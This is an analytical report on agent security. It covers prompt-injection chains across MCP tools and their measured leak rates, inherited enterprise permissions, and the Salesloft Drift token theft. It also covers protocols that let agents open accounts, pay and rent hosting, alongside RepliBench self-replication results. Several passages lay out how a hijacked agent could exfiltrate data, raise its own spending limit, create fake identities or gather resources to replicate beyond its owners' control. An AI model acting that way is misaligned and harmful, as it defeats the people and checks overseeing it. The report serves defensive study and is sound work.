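Agents with hand-written integrations also lack isolation if all their tool results end up in one context, so this weakness is not specific to MCP. The criticism about privilege applies more directly to the protocol, although access tokens can limit what each server does. A token's scope usually stays the same for the whole session, even after the agent has read an untrusted web page.

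### Whether the model goes along

A chain is dangerous only if the model follows the hidden instructions. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers, and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic model selection. The paper emphasizes that nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but the more useful figure is that the attack succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The most successful chain, which combined a tool that fetches web pages, a file reader and a mail tool, worked in eight of its ten runs.

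The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. The researchers think the model tended not to combine such unrelated tools. If so, the number of chains overstates the danger in a session with many unrelated tools and understates it in an ordinary office setup with related ones.

The web, file and mail chain was then tested with several models in five agent applications, using three styles of attack text. DeepSeek R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 runs each. The tools were the same throughout, so the choice of model greatly affected whether data leaked.

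This is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers used fixed attack texts, while a real attacker can keep revising them against a particular model. Even for these texts, no successes in 75 independent runs would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. Willison points out that security products advertised as catching 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security, where an attacker can try again.

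The success rates are not estimates for late-2026 models, because the newest models in any of the experiments described here, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025. The counts of tools and chains do not depend on the model in the same way. A better model makes each chain less likely to work, but adding tools still raises the number of chains and the damage that one successful chain can do.

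The experiments also removed a safeguard, because Cursor ran every call without asking the user. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones approved everything automatically. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on three of its paid plans. Approving calls one by one also offers limited protection against chained calls, because a person who sees only "read this file" has to remember which web page the agent opened five steps earlier.

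### Does the protocol itself make attacks easier?

All of this could happen without MCP if someone had connected the same tools. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure what the protocol adds. They ran 847 attack scenarios, some from two existing collections and some they wrote themselves, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. In one version the agent used tools through MCP servers, and in the other it called equivalent tools directly. The attack texts, prompting and network delay were the same in both. The attacker could plant text in outside data or control one of the connected servers.

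| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data from a server | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated replies from a tool | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a later doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), gives a slightly higher overall figure of 53.7% with MCP, which is the plain average of the results for the three attack types above. The thesis reports the same 847 scenarios, models and results for each type, so it is not an independent replication. The original paper does not explain how the 52.8% was calculated. Its abstract also gives the increase as 23–41%, although the table of results starts at 16.6 points.

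A bigger problem is that the baseline may not isolate the effect of the protocol. To do that, both versions of the agent would need to have all the tools in one context. Maloyan and Namiot describe the baseline only as equivalent tools with direct calls, and don't state whether those tools shared a context. This matters most for attacks that spread between servers, where the difference is largest. They attribute that difference to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. But direct calls whose results all go into one context have no boundaries either, and it is hard to see why the same text would then succeed three times as often through MCP. If the baseline kept the tools apart, the 41.6 points mostly measure the effect of putting them together.

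Two other results in the paper support the same conclusion. When the researchers connected more servers, with one under the attacker's control, success rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. All these runs used MCP, so the protocol cannot explain the rise, though without a matching series of direct calls we can't tell whether they would produce the same increase. When the researchers blocked data from passing between servers, success at spreading fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, well below the 19.7% for direct calls, even though the agent was still using MCP. The 8.7% calls for some caution because the paper gives it both for a strict block and for a defence whose default setting is looser, and elsewhere gives 31.7% for the looser setting.

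Combining tools probably does not explain the entire difference. Instructions hidden in one server's data need no second server, yet they succeeded 16.6 points more often with MCP. The MCP version may have presented the data to the model in a more persuasive way, but the experiment does not identify how. The protocol also allows one attack with no direct counterpart in the baseline. Through a feature called sampling, a server can request text from the host's model, and a malicious server can disguise its request as the user's. This attack worked 67.2% of the time.

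*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite overall result. In 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling, the usual way for an application to offer tools to a model directly, and 62.59% with MCP. But attacks aimed at the model, such as prompt injection, succeeded more often with MCP (68.28% against 59%). Attacks aimed at the surrounding software, such as tampering with the messages between agent and tool, succeeded much more often with function calling (about 88% against 57%).

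The overall figures are close to a simple average of these two groups, so which design does better depends on how common each kind of attack is. On these numbers, MCP would do worse overall if attacks on the model made up more than about 77% of the total. An attacker who can only plant text on a web page is limited to attacks on the model, and MCP did worse against those in both studies, by 9 points in one and 17 to 42 in the other. Gasmi and colleagues attribute MCP's better result against software attacks to its separation of the agent from the server that runs the tool, which makes it harder for an attacker who has compromised one part to control the next.

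*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) reports attack success rates across ten agents. Two kinds of attack already known from function calling succeeded about 20% of the time, while two that the benchmark classes as MCP-based succeeded 46% and 39% of the time. Because these are different attacks, the gap does not show whether the same attack would succeed more often with the protocol than without it.

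The evidence that putting several tools in one context is dangerous is therefore much stronger than the evidence that MCP doubles the success of attacks. A fairer experiment would test four versions of the same agent: with and without MCP, and with the tools in shared or separate contexts. If sharing a context caused most of the harm, replacing MCP with another protocol would achieve little. MCP would still contribute to the harm, because it makes shared contexts so easy to assemble.

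## Shared sign-in and inherited permissions

An agent usually can't use a person's account on a service until that person has signed in and approved the connection. An employee whose company offers twenty Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers would have to do this twenty times, and many people stop after the few they need most. In June 2026 the protocol's maintainers finished an extension that removes this work. They wrote on the MCP blog that companies already had the data and tools, but "the per-user authorization tax keeps most of them switched off". They gave no figures, but if "most" is right, removing the separate approvals would more than double the number of tools a typical employee's agent can reach.

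A consent screen is a deliberate barrier that lets the user refuse. When there are twenty of them, the repeated clicking is also an incidental barrier, because people give up before they finish. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension removes both barriers. An administrator decides in the employee's place, but nothing replaces the limit that the repeated clicking imposed.

### From one login to a tool call

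The extension relies on the company's identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra. With single sign-on, an employee logs in to the identity provider once and can then open the company's mail, chat and other applications without another password. Until now the identity provider was not involved when one of those applications requested data from another. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed involving it, so that employees would no longer have to connect services by hand and administrators could control which MCP servers people use.

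Suppose an engineer opens a code editor and asks its agent who last changed a file in the company's source code service. WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) describes the exchange in detail:

1. The engineer signs in to the editor with the company login, including any second factor. The identity provider gives the editor an ID token, which is a signed statement of who the engineer is.
2. The editor sends the ID token back to the identity provider and requests access to the source code server, with a scope such as reading files.
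3. The identity provider checks the request against the administrator's policy, which can depend on the engineer's groups and role and on the conditions of the login. It can refuse, or grant a narrower scope than the editor requested.
4. If the policy allows the connection, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. This is a signed message stating that this user may let this application reach this service with this scope. Only one service can accept it, and it expires quickly (after five minutes in one example).
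5. The editor presents the ID-JAG to the service's authorization server, the component that issues access tokens. The authorization server checks the signature and the names, applies any rules of its own, and returns an access token.
6. The editor attaches the access token to the agent's tool call, and the server returns the answer.

The consent screen used to come after the first step, on the source code service's own page. Steps 2 to 5 now happen between computers, without the engineer seeing anything.

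The service still has to work out which of its accounts belongs to the person named in the ID-JAG. WorkOS warns that mistakes here could let one person take over another's account. For instance, if a company gives a new employee the email address of someone who has left, a service that matches people by email alone would let the new employee into the old account.

Okta calls the method behind the extension Cross App Access. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) specify it in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. They say it grants access "without a direct user-approval step at the authorization server". They recommend it only for applications that can keep their own credentials secret, such as those running on a company's servers, and would keep the consent screen for the rest.

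Adoption is partial because the method works only if both the identity provider and the MCP server support it (InfoQ, 2026). At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The applications Claude and Visual Studio Code had added the extension, and seven server makers accepted it, including Atlassian, Figma and Supabase. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Tabata and Obuchi, 2026) describes an open-source version that is still experimental.

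### Permissions made for people

The maintainers' slogan for the extension is "Authorize once, inherit everywhere". An administrator enables a server for the organization, and each employee gets access based on the groups and roles they already have. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an IT engineer at a customer describes connecting 2,000 employees this way with "zero extra steps". An agent may therefore start its first session with access to services its user has never opened.

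Companies designed those groups and roles for people, often with broad permissions. A sales representative may be allowed to open any of 40,000 customer records, because nobody can predict which customer will phone. The representative opens perhaps 30 on an ordinary day. At that pace, opening all of them would take more than five years, while an agent that opens one record a second would finish in about eleven hours. Human slowness was another incidental barrier, and the company unknowingly relied on it when setting the permission.

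A person also uses some judgement when using a permission. A representative who received an email asking for the whole customer list would probably wonder why and might ask a colleague, whereas an agent may just comply. But the agent's speed also lets it find every customer affected by a faulty part in a morning, which the representative could not do.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program or person with authority that others lack, and it becomes confused when someone without that authority gets it to act for them. For example, a caretaker who is allowed to unlock every office is a confused deputy if a visitor without a key uses a convincing note to get him to open one.

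An agent hijacked by prompt injection uses its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. Its calls carry a valid token, so they look proper to the service that receives them. The more permissions the agent inherits, the more an attacker can do by hijacking it.

An MCP server can be a confused deputy too. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no login from callers but use stored credentials to reach the system behind them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar server, connected to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use and forgotten to add a login, so any caller could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

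Standards have dealt with one version of the problem by letting an access token specify which server should accept it. A malicious server that receives a user's token therefore cannot use it at another service. An ID-JAG has the same restriction. But this does not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent holds a valid token for every service it calls.

It would help if services could recognize an agent and give it fewer permissions than its user has. An ID-JAG identifies the user and the application, but Parecki and colleagues leave open how it should identify an agent acting for the user, and warn against using the application's identity in place of the agent's. A service can learn that a request came through Claude on behalf of an engineer, but it has no standard way to tell whether the engineer made the request or the agent decided to make it.

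### The case for central control

The defenders' case depends on how well the consent screen worked in companies, and they think it worked badly. An employee has little basis for judging whether a code editor should have access to the company's source code, a decision the IT department is responsible for. Tabata and Obuchi add that people who face repeated prompts begin to approve them blindly. When every employee decides separately, the company has no consistent policy to enforce and no list of what people have connected.

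With the extension, administrators set the policy in one place and get one record of which connections the identity provider has allowed. They can also revoke a departing employee's access without visiting every service. With separate approvals, administrators had to keep track of each one, and an old token on a forgotten service could keep working long after its owner had left.

The extension also reduces the need for static keys, which usually work for anyone who has them until someone revokes them. Bil Harmer, head of security at the database company Supabase, says in Anthropic's announcement that for teams using Supabase through Claude, either the user previously had to be an owner of the organization's account or the team had to give everyone personal access tokens. The maintainers say that repeated sign-ins push people toward brittle workarounds. If so, many companies that adopt inherited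 access will be giving up shared keys, and only a minority careful individual consent.

Finally, the extension keeps work and personal accounts apart. On an ordinary sign-in page, an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and company documents may then end up in a private folder. With the extension, the employee doesn't choose an account, and an administrator can block every other way of connecting a server.

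Most of these benefits are real, but two are smaller than the announcements suggest. The first is the audit trail. The identity provider can log the request for a token but nothing after it. According to the extension's security notes, which WorkOS quotes, this visibility "does not extend to the actual MCP traffic". The log would show that the engineer's editor obtained access to the source code server at 9:02, but not that the agent then copied four hundred files. To find that out, the company needs logs from the host, the server or a gateway.

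The second is revocation. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* says it takes effect immediately across all applications. Anthropic says more cautiously that access "expires fast". Once an administrator closes an account, the identity provider stops issuing ID-JAGs, but an access token that a service has already issued may work until it expires. An example in the draft by Parecki and colleagues shows a token lasting 24 hours, which is still much better than one that nobody remembers to revoke. Administrators can choose a shorter life, and Anthropic points out that this adds no work for employees, because the host renews the token without involving them.

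### What a compromised session can reach

A hypothetical company has 12 approved MCP servers, all of which use its single sign-on. A typical employee has connected five of them. The company then adopts inherited access, and the administrator enables all 12 for the employee's group.

| What goes wrong | Reach with separate consent | Reach with inherited access |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction hijacks the agent | The 5 servers that the employee connected | All 12 servers |
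| A thief steals the stored token for one server | That server, possibly for months | That server, until the token expires |
| A thief takes over the employee's company login | All 12 servers, after approving 7 more connections | All 12 servers at once |
| The employee leaves and IT closes the login | Every server where nobody has revoked access | All 12 servers, until the tokens expire |
| The administrator enables a dangerous server by mistake | Employees who choose to connect it | Everyone in the group |

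Inherited access helps against stolen tokens and forgotten accounts, where the old arrangement was weak. But it worsens hijacking, the danger that agents have added to those companies already knew. If the employee's five servers include three that hold private data, two that bring in untrusted text and two that can send data out, there are 12 possible attack chains using one of each kind. If the full set includes eight, five and five, there are 200.

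The administrator could avoid much of this by enabling fewer servers for each group or switching off individual tools. The company would then apply least privilege deliberately, and probably better than twenty consent screens did by accident. But companies are paying to have everything ready at the first login. Reed Shackelford of Webflow, a customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, praises the feature because it "turned AI into something people use instead of request".

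A token's limits depend on the employee's role, the conditions of the login and the application, but not on the task. In an example from WorkOS, engineers' code editors can only read source code, while the marketing team can read and edit internal documents. This is narrower than giving each application all of its user's permissions. But a marketing employee who asks an agent to summarize one document still gives it a token that can overwrite all the others.

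The same technology could support narrower tokens. A host may request a smaller scope than the policy allows, and the draft has a format for describing finer limits. When every token needed a consent screen, issuing one token per task would have meant one screen per task, which few users would tolerate. Now the host could obtain a reading token for a summary and a writing token for an edit without showing a consent screen. The host would have to set the scope before the model read any untrusted text, or a hidden instruction could lead it to request more. The launch announcements from Anthropic and MCP's maintainers mention limits by group, role and login conditions, but not by task.

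An identity provider can also require a fresh login before it issues an ID-JAG. A company could require this for its payroll server but not for the other eleven. The employee would then see one prompt, before something serious happened, and would have more reason to read it.

### One application with many customers' tokens

When one application holds tokens for many organizations, a single theft can expose data from many of them. This happened in August 2025 with Drift, a website chatbot owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift stored the resulting OAuth tokens. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. The attacker used them to open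 the customers' data without tricking an employee or guessing a password.

According to a timeline published by Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, the attacker first logged in to the company's Salesforce account late on 12 August and spent several hours on the 14th studying how its support team worked and how much data it could request. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesloft cut the connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Its staff found 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

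In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials and was searching the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that would open other systems. A second set of Drift tokens had given access to very few Google email accounts. Cloudflare said hundreds of organizations were affected, and CyberScoop quoted Larsen as saying that Google knew of more than 700 that might have been affected.

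Each customer's Salesforce account was separate, but one application held credentials for hundreds of them, so the separation gave little protection once someone broke into that application. The permissions were also broad, and it is hard to see why a website chatbot would need to export every support case a company has. The breach did not involve MCP or a misbehaving AI agent.

Short-lived tokens might have slowed the attacker, who waited almost five days between the first login and the theft, but they would not have helped if the attacker could keep collecting new ones from Drift. ID-JAGs suit applications that act for a signed-in employee, whereas a website chatbot answers strangers. For agents, the closest parallel is a company that runs them for thousands of customers and stores the tokens for all their connected services.

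### How MCP's authorization rules changed

MCP's first version had no authorization rules. Zhou and colleagues trace the later changes up to November 2025, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) continues the account to July 2026.

| Revision | Main change | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for remote servers, with a one-time secret for each sign-in | A thief who intercepts the sign-in code and tries to exchange it for a token |
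| June 2025 | Each token names its server, and servers must check the name | A malicious server that reuses a token elsewhere |
| November 2025 | Applications preferably identify themselves by a web address where they publish their details | Programs that register under a false identity |
| July 2026 | The maintainers mark automatic registration as obsolete, and hosts check which sign-in system sent a reply | An attacker who passes off one system's reply as another's |

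Dhamsania lists the last check as required in his table of changes, but treats it as a future requirement in his advice to companies.

Automatic registration, which the maintainers have now marked as obsolete, had removed an incidental barrier. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application with each service by hand before anyone can connect it, and some services review the request. This was impractical for MCP, where many hosts may need to connect to the same server. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program, including an attacker's, register itself with a sign-in system and receive an identity without human involvement. The two revisions after June 2025 were meant to keep the convenience while making applications easier to identify. Under the maintainers' twelve-month rule, the old method will stay available until at least July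 2027.

The July 2026 revision also created new work for developers by removing sessions from MCP. A server that needs to remember something between calls can give the model a string, called a handle, and expect it back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a hidden instruction could get the model to reveal a handle or use one the attacker supplied. A server is safe from this only if it checks that the handle in each request belongs to the user whose token came with that request.

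All these rules apply only if a server uses authorization. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* and Padilla both note that developers can still offer tools with no login.

### How many servers follow them

In the largest count, Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to collect 28,715 possible addresses, sent each an MCP handshake, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no login, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure overstates the danger. About 70% of all the live servers lacked OAuth, compared with almost 92% in Padilla's smaller sample.

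The servers that did use OAuth often used it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them in full and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers obtained nine entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

Those 119 are under 5% of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, and they are not a random sample. The researchers considered only servers that supported dynamic registration, which explains part of the 96.6%. They also had to drop 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls, which may well be better run. So although every tested server had a flaw, it doesn't follow that every MCP server does. The study also predates the July 2026 revision, so it can't show how many developers have adopted the newest rules.

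A smaller study suggests that developers follow the rules when their hosting platform applies them. Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, puts all of them behind its own OAuth system. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that none of the Smithery-hosted servers allowed access without a login, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. The 35% figure probably comes from about twenty servers, since the detailed results list only seven open ones. The explanation is still plausible, because Smithery provides a login for every server, while general hosting platforms leave developers to build their own.

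## Opening accounts, paying and renting computers

Shared sign-in gives an agent access only to services that somebody has already joined. To get anything else, such as a web address or a computer to run programs on, the agent needs a new account and usually a way to pay. Until recently its user had to provide both. The agent would stop at the sign-up page, and the user would fill in a form, enter a card number, solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) and copy an API key back to the agent. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* calls this sign-up process "a wall built for humans". It is annoying for a developer at the keyboard, but an agent running unattended can go no further.

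Only some of the barriers to an agent opening accounts, paying and renting computers were deliberate. The deliberate ones include CAPTCHAs and the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that financial companies run on identity documents to prevent fraud and money laundering. The card form is an incidental barrier, because sellers designed it only to collect money from people. Together these barriers kept an agent from gaining resources beyond those somebody had given it.

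*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes what an agent would need to operate without a human sponsor. First, it must hold money and cover its own costs. Its expected revenue over some period, E[R], must be at least C, its spending on running the model, tools, cloud computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Even a profitable agent depends on its host, which can close its account. To escape that dependence, it must start new copies faster than anyone shuts them down. Closing one account removes every copy that runs on it, so the agent needs several accounts for its copies to last, and every sign-up form slows the copying.

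### What the replication tests found

The best measurements of this barrier come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, uses 20 evaluations to test whether an agent could copy itself across the internet. They cover four abilities: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

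One task was to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, which included passing simulated email and text-message checks. Another was to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system with a generated selfie and a matching photograph of a fabricated identity card. AISI ran the tests in isolation and used simulated versions of outside services where it could.

The seven models AISI tested were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, starting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. Some persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw the identity card with simple graphics code. AISI expected models to get better at this soon, since better image generators had come out after the test.

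The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest versions. AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which is generous because an agent that submits a bad identity card to a real bank may not get nine more tries. However, some models identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue, so the scores reflect refusals as well as ability.

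AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model's success rate was below 5% in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These figures are averages over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the earlier one. Models were still strongest at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to them. A real agent would have to complete all four stages in sequence without anyone noticing. With an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would complete the sequence about 13% of the time.

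Both sets of scores are out of date, because they describe models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews only models available up to mid-2025 and does not update the scores. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. The grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

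Two newer findings suggest that account checks can matter less than RepliBench implies. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) is about agents that obtain machines by breaking into them, which requires neither an account nor money. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents in a cybersecurity test that created fake identities on a real platform. A human reviewer, rather than the sign-up process, stopped the most serious attempt.

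### From no account to a deployed site

While evaluators were measuring how well agents could get through sign-up, companies began removing it. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which sells hosting and web addresses as well as network services, and the payment company Stripe launched a protocol that lets an agent open an account, buy a domain name and put a website online. It has three parts, which Cloudflare (2026) calls discovery, authorization and payment. A user who has never dealt with Cloudflare would go through them like this:

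1. The user logs in to Stripe, starts a project with Stripe's command-line tool (a program controlled by typed commands), and asks a coding agent to build a site and put it on a new domain.
2. For discovery, the agent requests a catalogue of the services it can obtain. It chooses Cloudflare's domain registration based on the user's request, so the user doesn't need to know that the service exists.
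3. For authorization, Stripe acts as the identity provider and confirms to Cloudflare who the user is. Cloudflare finds no account under that person's email address, creates one, and returns credentials that the agent can use.
4. For payment, Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can charge. The agent never receives the card number. If the user has no card on file, the agent asks for one.
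5. The agent registers the domain and puts the site online.

If the user already has a Cloudflare account, step 3 includes an ordinary OAuth consent screen. This makes sense for protecting data, since only an existing account might contain any. But opening a new account also creates costs and legal duties.

The protocol standardizes sign-up as MCP standardizes access to tools. Cloudflare notes that companies had linked their account systems for years through one-off projects that nobody could reuse. Now any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's role. When InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* covered the launch, Amazon, Microsoft and Google still required a person to open a cloud account.

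### What still needs a person

InfoQ counted four actions that still needed a person at launch: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. Stripe also added a deliberate barrier by limiting the agent's spending to $100 a month per provider by default.

Some of this has since loosened. As of November 2026, Stripe's documentation still leaves sign-in to the user and instructs an agent to stop until the user has finished. But it also describes an option that accepts providers' terms without asking. To avoid interruptions, it advises users to sign in, link their providers and add a card before the agent starts. The agent may then be able to work through a whole session without human help. A linked provider stays authorized until the user removes it. For the services in its catalogue, Stripe instructs agents: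 "Do NOT tell the user to sign up manually".

The documentation gives $100 only as an example, so the default may have changed. According to the documentation, every limit applies to each provider separately, so a user who sets a general limit of $100 and uses three providers can lose $300 a month. The catalogue has more than 60 providers, up from 49 when Banna described an earlier expansion in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. With 60 providers at $100 each, an agent could spend up to $6,000 a month. Users can lower the total by setting a separate limit for each provider. Banna announced this feature along with a single view of all spending.

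Stripe also has a command for changing the limit, and says that every command has a form suitable for scripts and agents. Unless Stripe asks the user to confirm the change, an agent could raise its own limit. The separation between a project's test and live versions has the same problem. Banna writes that agents start in the test version, so an agent that goes "off-script" won't affect the live version. This protects against mistakes, but an agent trying to reach the live version may need only one command.

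Stripe is stricter with other platforms that want to offer the same service. Its *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for a private preview, requires fresh approval from an authorized user before the platform adds a payment method, raises a limit or creates anything. Stripe also warns platforms to treat providers' descriptions as untrusted text, which would help against prompt injection. Stripe may ask the account's owner for a legal name, a date of birth and an emailed code. For some accounts, however, the platform's own login can replace Stripe's, so the owner's identity may be only as reliable as the platform's checks.

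Even with a spending limit, an agent can buy the wrong thing. A commenter quoted by InfoQ noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent registered superseal.cc. The developer Patrick Hughes imagined an agent that keeps retrying a faulty request and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill overnight. A $100 limit would stop that loop at $100 if one provider made all the charges. It would not have stopped the agent from registering the wrong domain, because a domain costs little, and the buyer usually can't return it.

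### An hour of hosting without an account

In June 2026 Cloudflare stopped requiring a signed-in user for one kind of hosting. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) describes temporary accounts that let an agent without Cloudflare credentials put a small program or website online for 60 minutes. If somebody claims the account in that time, it becomes permanent. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes it. Willison (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, tried this with an application that GPT-5.5 had written, and it worked as Cloudflare described.

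When an agent tries to publish something without logging in, Cloudflare's command-line tool displays a message explaining how to get a temporary account, so the user doesn't have to tell the agent about the option. Continuing counts as accepting Cloudflare's terms, so the agent can accept them on its own.

Cloudflare replaced the sign-up form with deliberate limits, listed in its documentation, *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*. An account can have one database of up to 100 megabytes and 1,000 files of up to 5 megabytes each. Cloudflare limits how often anyone can create an account and may reject requests that look abusive. Each new account also requires a proof of work, a long calculation whose only purpose is to take time. The documentation's example has 16 million steps, and each needs the result of the one before, so extra computers cannot speed it up.

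The proof of work is the kind of engineered friction that Ohm and Frankle describe. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, it is easy for any program that can run for a minute. It therefore discourages somebody who wants thousands of accounts but hardly affects an agent that needs one. An agent can also partly get around the 60-minute limit by creating a new temporary account after the old one expires, although the new account's different address makes it awkward to run a lasting service. An hour could be enough for a hijacked agent that only needs somewhere to send stolen data.

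### Other ways for agents to pay

Payment protocols differ in how closely they tie a purchase to someone's permission. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes an open standard by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta for agents that shop for a buyer. The agent fills a cart and checks out, and the buyer delegates payment to it through a token. Each purchase therefore requires a person with a payment method.

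A protocol called x402, now hosted by the Linux Foundation, builds payment into web requests. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with a price and terms, the agent pays, and the server delivers, with no account or card form. Payments can use stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The exchange doesn't require a person to approve the purchase, so permission has to come from whoever put money in the agent's wallet.

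Cloudflare is building that kind of permission into its own wallets, which it announced on 4 August 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 explains in *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026) that a person controls the main wallet and moves a fixed sum, say $10, into a virtual wallet for the agent, so the agent can lose no more than that. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that identity is optional.

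A spending cap does not control what an agent buys. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that the spending controls apply to single payments, not to sequences. The same problem arises when an agent combines tools. A domain name, a mailing service and a list of addresses are cheap, ordinary purchases, but together they are enough for a spam campaign.

These systems are at an early stage. In August, users could only reserve a wallet name. By the end of September, a related service that lets businesses charge agents for each request was in a closed test for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States, according to *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

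### With a user's identity and without one

The Stripe protocol makes the largest difference to an agent that works for a signed-in user. The agent used to be limited to accounts the user had opened, but it can now open new ones with dozens of companies the user may never have heard of, including some that provide email, phone services and computers for rent. If one host refuses a request, the agent can open an account with another. A hijacked agent could do the same for an attacker, with the accounts in the user's name.

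Spending limits don't stop an agent from using free plans, which many online services offer, so it could open a large number of accounts without spending anything. The accounts and services it sets up can also outlast the session. Stripe writes the credentials for each service to a file in the project folder, and anyone who copies a working key from that file may be able to use it without going through Stripe again.

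In exchange, users and investigators get better records. When an agent signs up for services through web forms, there may be no list of the accounts it opened. With Stripe, the user can see every linked provider and the money spent on each, and a provider that detects abuse can trace the account to a Stripe customer. These records make it easier to clean up after an agent's mistake, but they are less useful against an attacker who needs the account for only a few minutes.

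An agent with no such identity gains much less. It can't use Stripe's protocol without a Stripe login, so it still has to pass an identity check, though now only Stripe's. A false or stolen identity that passes this check gives access to more than 60 services at once, each of which might otherwise have made its own checks. Without a Stripe login, the agent could still use temporary hosting and buy from sellers that accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that some companies already sell cloud computing and access to models this way. A program can control a cryptocurrency wallet because that requires only the wallet's cryptographic key. An agent that can buy access to a model also doesn't need to steal the model's weights, which was one of RepliBench's four stages.

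Such an agent would still have to earn enough to cover its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker reports running costs of around a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. On those figures, an agent could just about pay for its model, with $32 left for hosting, tools and fees. But they also cite a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance jobs to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to what today's agents can do, so the need to cover costs is probably a weaker barrier than it was.

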